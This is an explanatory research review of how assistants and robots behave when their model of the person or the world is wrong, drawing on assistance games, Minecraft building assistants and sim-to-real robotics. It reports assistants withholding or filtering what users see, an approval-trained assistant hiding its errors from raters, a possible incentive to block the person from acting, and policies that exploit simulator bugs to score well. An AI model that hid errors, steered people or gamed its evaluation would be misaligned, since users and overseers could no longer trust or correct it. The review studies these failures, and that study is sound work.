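A person can be vigilant only about what they can see, and an agent may also influence what they see. Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if another action would have the same effects and the same immediate reward but give the person strictly more information. One signal gives strictly more information than another if blurring or cutting the first could produce the second, but not the reverse.

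An agent that shares the person's goals often wants to inform them. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing. With a log, they run it only when it will work, which is worth 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns logging on. (Training on the approval of raters who can't see everything can instead reward an assistant for hiding the error.)

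Emmons and colleagues find three situations in which the best assistant withholds information. In the first, withholding information is the assistant's only way to communicate something it knows. For example, a user lists the available versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the rest of the system. The assistant hides the incompatible ones, so the user picks one that works. A user who knows the assistant does this learns more from the filtered list than from the full one. The assistant doesn't need to hide anything if it can explain the problem without any downside and the user understands the explanation.

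The second situation arises when the assistant needs to learn what the user prefers. For example, a user has to choose between two computers, both built for ordinary processing. The assistant will later choose computers for this user, so it needs to learn whether they would prefer one with graphics processors. It makes one of the computers look like a graphics machine and observes which the user picks. The assistant doesn't need to do this if the user can tell it their preference.

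The third reason is the person's own mistakes. For example, a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong setting is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual page, which identifies the right setting and its value, or a short summary, which identifies only the right setting. With the summary, the user expects the right setting to be worth 4.

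A user who reads the manual learns whether the right setting is worth 1 or 7, which are equally likely. If the user is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they pick the right setting 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, so the manual is worth 3.86 on average. A user who reads only the summary expects the right setting to be worth 4 and picks it 98% of the time, so the summary is worth 3.93. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every positive β, there is some game in which the assistant does best to withhold information because the user chooses better without it.

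### When the assumed mistakes are wrong

If the assistant's human model is right, withholding information in these cases raises the person's reward, so it isn't a failure by the definitions used here. Some people would still object to an assistant that manages what they see, but these games don't reward being informed for its own sake.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. Real users usually don't know the policy, so they may think the filtered list of versions is complete. If the assistant has wrongly hidden the only version that works, they can't choose it, but they could have if the assistant had shown it with a warning.

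The assistant's model of the user's mistakes can also be wrong. If the user's actual β is 0.5, the summary is worth 3.52 and the manual 3.71, but an assistant that assumes β = 1 still shows the summary. That choice would leave the user 0.07 better off if β were 1, but at 0.5 it leaves them 0.19 worse off. Whether this counts as harm depends on what the user would have done alone, since the summary is still better than guessing but worse than reading the manual.

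A simulated shopping game from the same paper can test for steering. Each of five products has two qualities, with scores drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a product's value is the sum of its two scores. The shopper sees the first score for every product, and the assistant sees the second score for two of them. The assistant can hide products before the shopper chooses. In 30,000 trials for each setting, Emmons and colleagues found that if the shopper chooses almost at random, the assistant does best to hide four of the five products, which makes the choice for the shopper. It should hide fewer if the shopper is more rational.

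They didn't test an assistant that is wrong about the shopper, but the rules are simple enough to calculate the result. Suppose the assistant assumes that the shopper picks at random, when the shopper really always picks the visible product with the highest first quality:

| Products hidden | Modeled value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
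| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The assistant hides more products when it can, because each hidden product raises the modeled value. True value rises slightly when one product is hidden, then falls as more are hidden. With four hidden, the shopper is worse off than with no assistant. This meets the definition of an adversarial failure, even though the assistant and the shopper have the same reward. The example shows that an assistant can steer a person whose goals it shares, but it doesn't show that this is likely, since the losses are small and the example assumes an extreme error about the shopper.

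Repeating the game might not correct the error. With only one product visible, every shopper makes the same choice, so the assistant never sees evidence that this shopper chooses well. A robot that always bypasses the off switch also never finds out what the person would have decided. A robot that wrongly trusts people does see their decisions, and can notice their mistakes if it later learns how the actions would have turned out.

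## Assistants tested with simulated people they were not trained for

In games as small as the off-switch game, researchers can calculate the loss from a wrong human model in a few lines of arithmetic. Larger games need experiments, and the cheapest substitute for a real person is a simulated one. Researchers write several human models, train one assistant on each, and then test every assistant with every model. The results form a square table, with each assistant paired with its own training model on the diagonal. In every other cell, the assistant's human model is wrong, and the researchers know exactly how because they wrote both models. If they also record how each simulated person does alone, they can tell whether a wrong model only reduces the assistant's benefit or leaves the person worse off than with no assistant.

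### Helping someone who is still learning

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran this test on assistants for people who don't yet know what they like. Each game has four options and lasts 50 rounds. Each option gives 1 point with a fixed probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and otherwise gives nothing. In each round the person asks for an option, and the assistant plays either that option or a different one. Only the person sees whether it gave a point, so the assistant learns about the rewards only from what the person asks for next.

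If a person already knows the payoffs and asks for the best option more often than any other, an assistant can help simply by playing whatever they have requested most. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected total loss from this rule stays finite however long the game lasts, but that the rule can fail permanently with someone who is still learning the payoffs.

Suppose a person has lunch every day at one of two cafés. They know that the first is worth 0.5 to them, but they don't know that the second is worth 1 on 80% of days and 0 on the rest. They always ask for the café with the better average so far. Their first visit to the second café goes badly, so they now ask for the first. Once the assistant books the first café on a day when the person has asked for it, they never return to the second. They learn nothing about the second café from that lunch, so they ask for the first again,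 and every request adds to the count that the assistant relies on. From then on, they get an average of 0.3 less per day than they would at the second café.

A person this cautious would get stuck without an assistant too, so the proof alone shows that the assistant failed to help, not that it did harm. A better assistant could have kept the person from getting stuck by booking each café now and then regardless of the requests, at longer and longer intervals. Chan and colleagues prove that with such a schedule the average loss per round shrinks to zero if the person asks most often for whichever option has the best average so far.

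The experiments used six simulated people:

- The ε-greedy learner asks for the option with the best average so far 90% of the time and for a random one 10% of the time.
- The win-stay-lose-shift learner repeats a request that paid and switches at random after one that didn't.
- The Thompson learner asks for each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far.
- The UCL learner (for "upper credible limit") favors options it is unsure about, with some noise. Researchers proposed it as a model of how people play such games.
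- The Gittins learner follows a strategy that is optimal for a player who discounts future payoffs, and does very well alone.
- The informed person knows the payoffs, asks for the best option 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise.

For each simulated person, Chan and colleagues trained a neural network with PPO as the assistant. The table shows how many points each person gained or lost per game compared with playing alone. Always playing the best option would earn 40 points on average, and the Gittins learner earns about 37 alone.

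| Person the assistant assumes | Actual ε-greedy | Actual win-stay | Actual Thompson | Actual UCL | Actual Gittins | Actual informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 1.76 | −1.09 | 0.24 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | −0.60 | 3.75 | 0.66 | −1.19 | −0.28 | 1.17 |
| Thompson | −2.18 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.51 | −0.77 | 1.24 |
| UCL | −2.20 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 2.43 | −0.85 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −0.11 | −2.21 | −1.53 | 0.74 | −0.71 | −3.09 |
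| Informed | −3.95 | −1.97 | −0.19 | 1.28 | −1.50 | 1.46 |

The ε-greedy learner gains 2.13 points from the right assistant and loses 3.95 with one that assumes an informed person. The two people behave similarly, since each has a favorite 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise. But the informed person's random requests are mistakes that an assistant should override, while the learner's are their only way of trying something new. An assistant that overrides the learner's random requests probably removes exploration the learner would have done alone, which would explain why this failure is harmful when the one in the café example was not.

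In 16 of the 30 mismatched pairs, the person does worse than alone. The wrong model may not have caused all of these losses. Even with an assistant that has the right model, the Gittins learner scores 0.71 points lower than alone, although an assistant that played every request unchanged would have caused no loss. PPO evidently failed to find the best response, and only a best response is guaranteed to do no worse than no assistant. Four of the 16 losses are smaller than 0.71 points, and the other 12 are larger, some several times larger.

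### Which assumptions carry over

The assistant trained for the ε-greedy learner harms only the Gittins learner, who hardly needs help. The assistants trained for the Gittins learner and the informed person each harm four of the five other people. Chan and colleagues do not establish which kinds of learner the same assistant can help, but their other results suggest part of an answer.

In one variant of the game, the assistant either plays an option itself or lets the person choose. An assistant trained with a learner first tries the options on the person's behalf, then watches what they choose, and finally plays the option it estimates to be best. An assistant trained with an informed person skips the first stage, because someone who knows the payoffs learns nothing from it. Trying the options early helps most learners, whatever their exact strategy. An informed person loses little from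 it, which fits the small gain of 0.24 in the table.

The assistant for the win-stay-lose-shift learner relies on a more fragile assumption, that the person repeats a request if the last option gave a reward and changes it if it didn't. This lets the assistant work out every reward and follow any strategy, including the optimal one. Alone, this learner falls a little over 7 points short of always playing the best option. With the right assistant the shortfall is 3.5, close to the Gittins learner's 3.2. So a person who plays badly can be easier to help than one who plays well, if their requests reveal more. Across 12 variants of the simulated learners, the shortfall with an assistant was smaller when the learner's first five requests carried more information about the best option (a correlation of −0.82).

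But the code works only with people who use it. When a UCL learner changes a request, they may just be curious about another option. They lose 1.19 points with an assistant that treats the change as a report of failure. The Gittins learner's requests also reveal a lot about payoffs, and the assistant trained on them may depend on a different code.

An assistant can help people even when its assumption about them leads to badly wrong inferences. Chan and colleagues also had a program infer the payoffs from five requests, assuming that the person making them already knew the payoffs. For three of the five learners, including UCL, its conclusions were worse than if it had seen no requests. Yet the UCL learner gained 1.28 points from an assistant that made the same assumption. This learner's requests are noisy, and an assistant that sticks to the most common one probably removes more noise than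 useful exploration.

### An assistant for building houses

The Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues is far larger. A builder and an assistant work in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. Only the builder sees a blueprint of the house. Both players gain 1 point for each block placed or removed correctly and lose 1 point for each mistake. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier assistance games, so the assistant can't keep a list of goals and update the probability of each.

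PPO failed here even with the right human model. The assistant's reward depends on the builder's moves as well as its own, and a sensible guess about a hidden blueprint is often wrong. Early in training, the assistant mainly learns that placing blocks tends to lose points, so it ends up doing almost nothing. Of the 21 variants Laidlaw and colleagues tried, the best contributed 7% of the house. The worst placed so many wrong blocks that the builder it had trained with finished 62% of the house instead of 71%.

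The best variant received points only for the blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant may have an incentive to stop the person from acting so that it can place the blocks instead. They don't report seeing this happen. If it did, it would be an adversarial failure, and one of their main measures would not detect it, because a builder who can't reach the house also takes fewer actions.

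AssistanceZero predicts the goal separately from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs the result and value of each move, and here both depend on the hidden blueprint. The network in AssistanceZero therefore also uses the history of the game to predict which block belongs in each cell and what the builder will do next.

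The program chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations. In each one, it picks a promising move for itself, samples a move for the builder from its predictions, and scores the result by averaging over its guesses about the blueprint. It then favors the moves that did best. During training, it corrects the network by comparing its predictions with the real blueprint and the builder's real moves.

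### Eight models of a builder

Laidlaw and colleagues made eight simulated builders in three ways. They trained two to maximize the score alone, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO builder approximates a Boltzmann-rational person. Three others imitate recordings of five people, who built 18 houses in all, half of them with a human helper. One learned from the solo recordings, one from the recordings with a helper, and one from both. The last three use piKL, a method also used for the board game Diplomacy, which searches for high-scoring moves but stays close to what an imitation model would do.

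The table compares four of the builders with real people. The second column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model assigned to the moves people made when building alone.

| Builder | Probability of the person's actual move | House finished after 5 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0005% | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 0.1% | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 15% | 17% | 71% |
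| piKL, all recordings | 14% | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The score-maximizing builders are much too fast and predict people's moves very badly. The imitation model predicts single moves best but builds too slowly, probably because its small errors add up and lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover. The piKL builder is slightly less accurate on single moves but comes much closer to how people build over a whole game.

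Laidlaw and colleagues then trained one AssistanceZero assistant with each builder and tested every assistant with all eight builders, for 100 games per pair. The next table shows how many blocks the builder had to place or break. "Most lifelike" means the piKL builder based on all the recordings.

| Assistant's training partner | Actions by the most lifelike builder | Median actions across all eight builders | Median share of house finished |
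|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 250 | 241 | 87% |
| PPO builder | 230 | 227 | 89% |
| AlphaZero builder | 215 | 212 | 84% |
| Imitation builders | 204–208 | 190–204 | 85–88% |
| piKL builders | 183–192 | 176–182 | 87–89% |

Assistants trained with the score-maximizing builders did worst, but they still tended to help. The assistant that used the PPO builder as its human model saved the most lifelike builder 20 actions, compared with 67 for the assistant with the right model. Using the wrong model lost about 70% of the benefit but did no damage.

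The same holds for most of the table. In 38 of the 56 mismatched pairs, the builder finished at least as much of the house as they did alone, with fewer actions. Eleven pairs had mixed results, and in ten of these the builder finished up to five percentage points less of the house but also took fewer actions. In the remaining seven pairs, all with the PPO builder, the builder finished less and took more actions. That builder did worse even with its own assistant. It nearly completes a house in five minutes alone, so an assistant can add little, and any wrong blocks have to be removed. Differences of a few actions between pairs may be due to chance, since each pair played only 100 games.

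The imitation builder based on all the recordings predicted people's moves best, but the piKL builders produced better assistants. Similarly, Milli and Dragan found that a robot learned no more about teachers' goals from a model that predicted their actions better. A designer who chooses a human model by its accuracy on single moves may therefore not choose the one that produces the best assistant.

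### The assistant with real builders

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the AssistanceZero assistant trained with the most lifelike builder on 16 people. Each person built the same house five times. After a practice build, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an imitation-trained assistant and with an experienced human player, in an order that varied to balance out the effect of practice. Participants did not know which helper they had. The imitation-trained assistant had first learned to predict a builder's moves without seeing the blueprint, and then to copy a human helper. Developers train language models in a similar way before they use human ratings.

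| Helper | Average helpfulness rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Imitation-trained assistant | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Experienced human | 4.0 |

People placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

The AssistanceZero results are good evidence that an assistant trained only with a simulated person can help real people, even though no simulated builder matched them exactly. They are weaker evidence about how much a bad human model reduces an assistant's helpfulness, because nobody in the study worked with an assistant trained on one. Comparing AssistanceZero with the imitation-trained assistant doesn't isolate that effect, because their whole training methods differed and the imitation-trained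 assistant had barely helped even the simulated builder, contributing about 3% of the house.

### Why the bandit assistant does more harm

The bandit assistant makes the final choice in every round, so if it misreads a request, the person can't refuse the wrong option. The Minecraft assistant works beside the builder, who can ignore it or undo what it did. Removing a wrong block takes about one action, but a bandit round spent on a bad option can't be recovered. Minecraft games also last up to 1,500 steps, compared with 50 in the bandit task, which leaves more time to correct an early misreading.

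The simulated people also differ in what they know at the start. Every builder sees the blueprint, and builders vary mainly in speed and style. A bandit learner has to discover what is good, and the assistant controls what they can discover. The assistant's mistakes can therefore make the learner's later requests worse, and those requests are the only evidence that could correct the assistant.

No experiment has varied these features one at a time between the two games, so their relative importance is uncertain. One result suggests that control over the final action isn't the whole explanation. Chan and colleagues repeated part of their test with the person and the assistant taking turns, so the person's own choices counted in half the rounds. With almost every learner, an assistant that assumed the person was informed still did worse than no assistant.

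Some designs limit the assistant's control. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, trained assistants that add a correction to a pilot's commands in Lunar Lander and in a simulated quadrotor task. The assistant gets no information about where the pilot wants to go, and its reward covers only what matters for any destination, such as not crashing. It therefore can't be wrong about the pilot's goal, but it can help only with safety. An assistant trained on that reward alone could cancel every command and keep the craft where it is, so they trained it to make the smallest corrections that keep the safety score above a threshold. The assistants improved the performance of both human and simulated pilots.

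### Structured and black-box models of drivers

The Minecraft builders differ in how much their designers assumed about people. A score-maximizing builder needs no recordings because its designer has decided what people want and how they choose. An imitation model assumes very little, so it depends on its data. Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues compared these approaches in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction), for a self-driving car trying to pass a slower driver.

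The structured model assumes that the other driver maximizes a weighted sum of features, such as progress and distance from other cars, and learns the weights by inverse reinforcement learning. The black-box model is a neural network that predicts the driver's moves directly. With a simulated driver who fit the structured model's assumptions, the black-box model needed about a hundred times as much data to do almost as well. The car using it also had to collect that data by driving near the person while the model's predictions were still poor.

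Choudhury and colleagues then altered the simulated driver in seven ways and retrained both models for each. The structured model still did better for four of the altered drivers, including one with blind spots. For a driver who planned only one step ahead, the black box did better after about 500 samples. The black box did much better with a driver who panicked and stopped whenever a car came up close behind. In a separate test, they trained both models on the original driver and ran them with the altered ones. The structured model did better every time, even with the drivers for whom the black box had done better after retraining.

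*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2020), a revised version of the paper, replaces the driving task because most wrong predictions in the old one happened to produce the right plan. Those predictions had the other driver moving out of the way, which was what the car needed. In the new task, trucks block the road ahead, and the car should merge in front of a driver in the next lane, who will make room if the car moves over.

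The black-box model never learned to merge from its own driving. At first it predicted that the other driver would not react, so the car waited for them to pass, and its data never included a driver making room. It caught up only when Swamy and colleagues gave it examples from a car that already merged well. The car using the structured model merged from the start, because that model assumes that drivers avoid collisions.

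In the new task, the black box no longer outperformed the structured model for any altered driver, but this was partly luck. One driver aggressively tried to stay in front of the robot car. The structured model wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down, so the car merged. With a correct prediction, the car would have waited, because its planner looked only a few steps ahead and did not account for the later benefit of merging. Swamy and colleagues expect black-box models to do better in general if given enough of the right data.

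Both versions of the paper measure performance by the robot car's reward, which counts the other driver only as something to avoid hitting. They show how errors in a human model affect a robot's success, but a forced merge may score well and still leave the other driver worse off, so the results can't be sorted into harmless and harmful failures.

### What the simulated people have in common

A cross-test covers only the errors that its designers thought of. None of the bandit players changes what it wants between rounds or gets tired of an assistant that ignores requests. All eight builders want exactly the house in the blueprint, and the three piKL builders also plan each move as if the assistant will never do anything. A real builder might leave the roof to an assistant that is good at roofs, or stop working when the assistant keeps getting in the way. Only the builders based on recordings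 with a human helper could have learned such habits.

The share of harmful pairs also depends on which learners are in the table. It would have been higher if Chan and colleagues had included three more like the Gittins learner, which does so well alone that an assistant mostly hinders it. So neither 16 in 30 nor 7 in 56 is an estimate of how often a wrong model would harm real people.

These tables also don't show whether an assistant steers toward its model's errors, because they cover each assistant at only one level of optimization. Laidlaw and colleagues switched off AssistanceZero's search after training and found that the assistant helped just as much, but they tried this only with the builder it had trained with. A test for steering would repeat the whole table at several stages of training. Researchers now run similar cross-tests with language models playing the user, and the same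 check would be possible there.

Assistants can also be tested with real people instead of simulated ones. This requires at least two assistants that differ only in their human model, both working with the same kind of participants, as in experiments with the cooking game Overcooked.

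## Robots trained in simulation and run in the real world

Unlike researchers who write their own simulated people, engineers who train a robot in a physics simulator never know all the differences between the simulator and the world. The simulator is fast and falls do no damage, but the policy then has to run on a machine with flexible joints and an aging battery. Engineers have worked this way for decades, so robotics has the longest record of how optimized policies behave when their model is wrong. Most of that record concerns physics rather than people, which makes the failures easier to measure.

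### Where the gap comes from

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the resulting difference in performance. A large reality gap can be harmless. For example, a robot that navigates by touch will perform just as well if the simulator gets the floor's color wrong.

Much of the mismatch between simulation and reality comes from contact between objects. When a gripper closes on a sponge, the sponge deforms, and its surface may stick, slip and release within a moment. Simulators usually reduce this to a few contact points and a simple friction rule, because the full calculation would be too slow. Simulated motors typically deliver the requested force at once, while real ones lag, and they weaken as the battery's voltage drops. On a real robot, messages between parts can also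 arrive late or not at all. Simulated sensor noise is often the same everywhere, whereas a real depth camera loses patches of the image at the edges of objects. Simulators also tend to leave out wear, heat and the safety system that stops an arm at a virtual wall.

### Degradation and exploitation

Some policies fail only because they meet conditions they never trained for. Suppose a robot has learned to pick up cups using perfect depth images, but its real camera misses the rim of the cup, so the gripper closes too early. Because the simulation left out this flaw, the robot never learned to handle it, but the omission isn't why training favored this way of grasping.

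In exploitation, training selects a behavior because the simulator scores it wrongly. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts of this from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which copy and randomly alter the best-scoring designs over many generations. In one case, soft robots made of small cells were evolved to move quickly over the ground. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Parts moved farther during each long step, so a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, which gave the robot energy it would not have gained in reality. Robots with very few cells benefited most and had the most descendants, until the population consisted of tiny robots that vibrated across the floor.

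In another case, from 1997, the designs were programs for braking aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The best ones applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the computer sometimes recorded it as zero. The simulator then calculated no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave the program a perfect score.

These accounts show that exploitation happens, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues picked the most interesting of 90 submissions, and both of these designs existed only in simulation. Some of their other cases came from a mistake in the reward, not a false model. For example, creatures rewarded for speed evolved into tall towers that fell over, and a real tower would fall just as fast.

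### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, trained nine navigation policies in a simulator, then had each one drive the same routes in a real room and in a 3D scan of that room, for 810 runs in total. Under the settings of a public competition held that year, a simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot stops when it touches something. A policy could exploit the sliding in simulation by steering into a wall, sliding around the corner and getting credit for a straight line through the wall.

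With sliding turned on in the test simulator, a policy's success rate in simulation correlated only weakly with its success rate on the real robot (0.18). Turning sliding off raised the correlation to 0.84. The next table shows average scores, where 1 means reaching every goal by the shortest path and 0 means never reaching a goal.

| Policies | Simulated buildings, sliding on | Simulated buildings, sliding off | Real robot in the lab |
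|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained with sliding | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Six trained without sliding | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The policies trained with sliding lost more performance without it, but on average they did no worse than the others on the real robot. The lab contained only cardboard obstacles, while the simulated buildings were full of furniture, so the policies may have had fewer occasions to rely on sliding. The two groups also trained with different amounts of motor noise. The table therefore doesn't show how much exploiting the simulator hurts a real robot's performance, but it suggests that a policy can depend on a simulator's mistake and still do well wherever the mistake doesn't matter.

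### When more optimization makes real robots worse

In *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software*, Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016) ran a test for steering on a swarm of 20 small wheeled robots. They kept the simulator fixed and varied the amount of optimization. The robots had four minutes to gather on one of two black circles, and the score was the share of the swarm on the circle with more robots. An evolutionary algorithm tuned the 50 parameters of the neural network that controlled each robot. In each iteration, it tested 100 networks ten times each in simulation, kept the best 20 and replaced the rest with altered copies of those 20.

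Birattari and colleagues ran this process 30 times. In each run, they saved the best network after 4, 16, 64 and 256 iterations, and tested each one once in simulation and once on the real swarm. Between 64 iterations (64,000 simulated trials) and 256 iterations (256,000 trials), the average score rose in simulation and fell in reality. Both changes were statistically significant.

This is the pattern of an adversarial failure. Birattari and colleagues compare it to overfitting, where a program learns its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. They didn't trace what the later networks relied on, so it is unclear whether those networks exploited a specific flaw in the simulator, as the vibrating robots did, or had just become too specialized. They also call the result preliminary because it covers one method and one task. However, it fits the same group's earlier experiments,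 in which a simpler type of controller scored lower than a neural network in simulation but higher in reality.

### Simulators learned from data

Because accurate rules for contact are hard to write, many engineers now train a neural network, called a world model, on recordings to predict the effects of a robot's actions. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) explains that the usual protections against overfitting can make a world model accurate in situations like those in its data, but optimization steers the policy toward situations where data are scarce and the model overestimates how well the policy will do. The optimizer's curse works the same way, except that here the choice is among policies that unfold over many steps. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) reports that planners using learned models overestimated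 how well their plans would work, especially in tasks where two moving bodies touch, such as catching a ball in a cup.

The newest world models generate video. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, describe how a robot arm trained in one can go wrong:

1. The model receives recent camera images and the arm's next movements, and generates the images that should follow. It then continues from its own images, so small errors grow.
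2. In some attempts the gripper misses the object, but the generated video shows the object rising with it.
3. A second network looks at the video and records a success.
4. Training makes the movements behind that success more likely. As the policy changes, its movements become less like the recorded ones, and the model makes more mistakes.
5. The real arm repeats the movements and closes on nothing.

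Jiang and colleagues compared their method, WoVR, which includes several protections against this, with an earlier method, WMPO, which treats the generated video as accurate. Each figure in the table is the success rate over 90 real-world trials, 30 for each of three tasks.

| Policy | Franka arm | Piper arm |
|---|---|---|
| Before training in the world model | 51.1% | 15.5% |
| After WMPO | 64.5% | 18.9% |
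| After WoVR | 80.0% | 28.9% |

Even the unprotected method improved the robots' performance. If its policy exploited the model's errors, that only made the improvement smaller. The comparison doesn't show how much smaller, because WoVR also uses a better video model.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real world. It proves that such pairs are essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. But the two policies may differ only slightly in value, and the optimizer may choose neither of them. The paper therefore also defines a weaker standard that tolerates small reversals, and uses Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma to calculate how far ahead an agent can plan and still meet that standard.

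### Matching the simulator to the robot

The most direct remedy is system identification, which means measuring the real robot and adjusting the simulator to match. If a box sliding at 1 meter per second stops after 17 centimeters, its friction coefficient is 1²/(2 × 9.81 × 0.17), or about 0.3, and the engineer enters that number in the simulator. Engineers match delays and control rates the same way. Aljalbout and colleagues report that system identification has repeatedly proved crucial in navigation, walking and manipulation.

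Tuning a simulator's parameters can't help if its equations have the wrong form. For example, no friction coefficient will make a rigid box behave like a sponge. Engineers can instead train a network to predict the remaining error and add its output to the simulator's, as one group did for the aerodynamic forces on a fast-flying drone. Kadian and colleagues had a noise model based on measurements of their robot's motors, but their simulator predicted real performance best with the noise set to zero. Real motors are noisy, so the noise model probably had the wrong form.

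### Randomizing the simulator

Domain randomization varies an inaccurate simulator instead of trying to correct it. Each training run has different friction, lighting or delays, so that the real world may look like one more variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures to train a network to locate objects. The network was accurate to 1.5 centimeters on real images, and a robot used it to grasp objects among clutter.

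Two years later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to movement. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), they trained a policy entirely in simulation to solve the puzzle with a five-fingered hand. Their training program made the randomized environments steadily harder. The policy also had a memory, and while running, it showed signs of learning about the hand it controlled. Since then, drones trained in simulation have beaten human champions at racing.

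*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) works out when domain randomization provably succeeds. The analysis assumes that the designer has M simulators, one of which matches the real world exactly, and that training finds the policy with the best average score over all M. The loss is how much worse this policy scores in the real world than the best policy for the real world.

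Suppose some policy has a loss of at most C in each of the M simulators. Its average loss is then at most C. The trained policy minimizes average loss, so its average is also at most C, and its losses across the M simulators add up to at most M × C. Since no loss can be negative, its loss in the one simulator that matches reality is at most M × C.

It remains to find a policy with a small C, and this is where memory comes in. A policy that remembers what has happened can try a few actions, work out which simulator it is in and then act accordingly. A robot that feels its foot slip can take shorter steps from then on. Without memory, it has to use one compromise gait on every floor. For a run of H steps, Chen, Hu and colleagues prove that the loss is at most a constant times

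D√(M³H log(MH))

where D limits the average time the robot needs to get from any situation to any other. Ignoring the logarithm, a run 100 times as long allows only 10 times the total loss, so the loss per step falls to a tenth. If every two simulators differ clearly somewhere, the loss grows even more slowly. In the general case, they also prove that no policy can avoid a loss that grows with the square root of H.

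If the robot can get into situations it can't leave, one early mistake can hurt its performance at every later step, and the loss may grow in proportion to H. If the set of simulators is infinite, as when friction can take any value in a range, training has to produce simulators close to reality reasonably often. The main part of the bound is divided by the fraction of simulators that are close, so it is 100 times larger if only 1% are. Wider randomization makes the set more likely to include the real world, but also makes close matches rarer. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies how to avoid this problem by using recordings from the real robot to concentrate the randomization on plausible values.

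### Penalties for uncertainty and more real data

With a learned model, the designer can also discourage the policy from going where the model is unreliable. A common way to find those places is to train several networks on the same data and look for where their predictions disagree, which tends to be where data are scarce. Kurutach and colleagues pick one of the networks at random for each simulated step, and every five updates they check whether the policy has improved under at least 70% of the networks. If it hasn't, they soon stop training and collect new data. In simulated tasks, their method needed about a hundredth of the data to match the best model-free methods, which learn without a model.

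*MOPO* (2020) found that subtracting a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain worked significantly better than using no penalty. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that such penalties may work partly because they happen to discourage states at the edge of what simulated runs can reach, which cause a separate problem. Several networks can also make the same mistake, and *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* concludes that using more than one isn't enough to prevent exploitation.

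*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the reward for success in generated video according to how unreliable the video is estimated to be. A network trained on generated clips alongside recordings of what really happened estimates each clip's unreliability, H, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the reward by (1 − αH), where α sets the strength of the penalty. A success in a clip with H = 0.5 loses 15% of its reward if α is 0.3, and half if α is 1. The best strength depended on the task, because a strong penalty also discards useful experience. On a real humanoid robot, the success rate rose from 67.5% to 80%, but that is only five more successes in 40 trials.

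Shorter simulated runs leave errors less time to build up. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), a policy trained on short runs for a simulated hopping robot earned about as much reward as its model predicted, with no sign that it exploited the model's errors. WoVR limits errors in a similar way, by starting many of its simulated runs from recorded moments just before a critical step, such as a grasp.

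The remaining remedy is to collect more data on the real robot. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recommends doing this whenever a policy exploits the model, then retraining the model on the new data. WoVR does this once, partway through training. Jiang and colleagues also compared ways of using 2,500 recorded attempts per group of tasks, on a benchmark where a conventional simulator stood in for the real world. Using the attempts to train the policy directly raised its success rate from 40.5% to 44.6%. Using them to build a world model and training the policy inside it raised the rate further, even though the model was flawed, to 50.9% with WMPO and 69.5% with WoVR.

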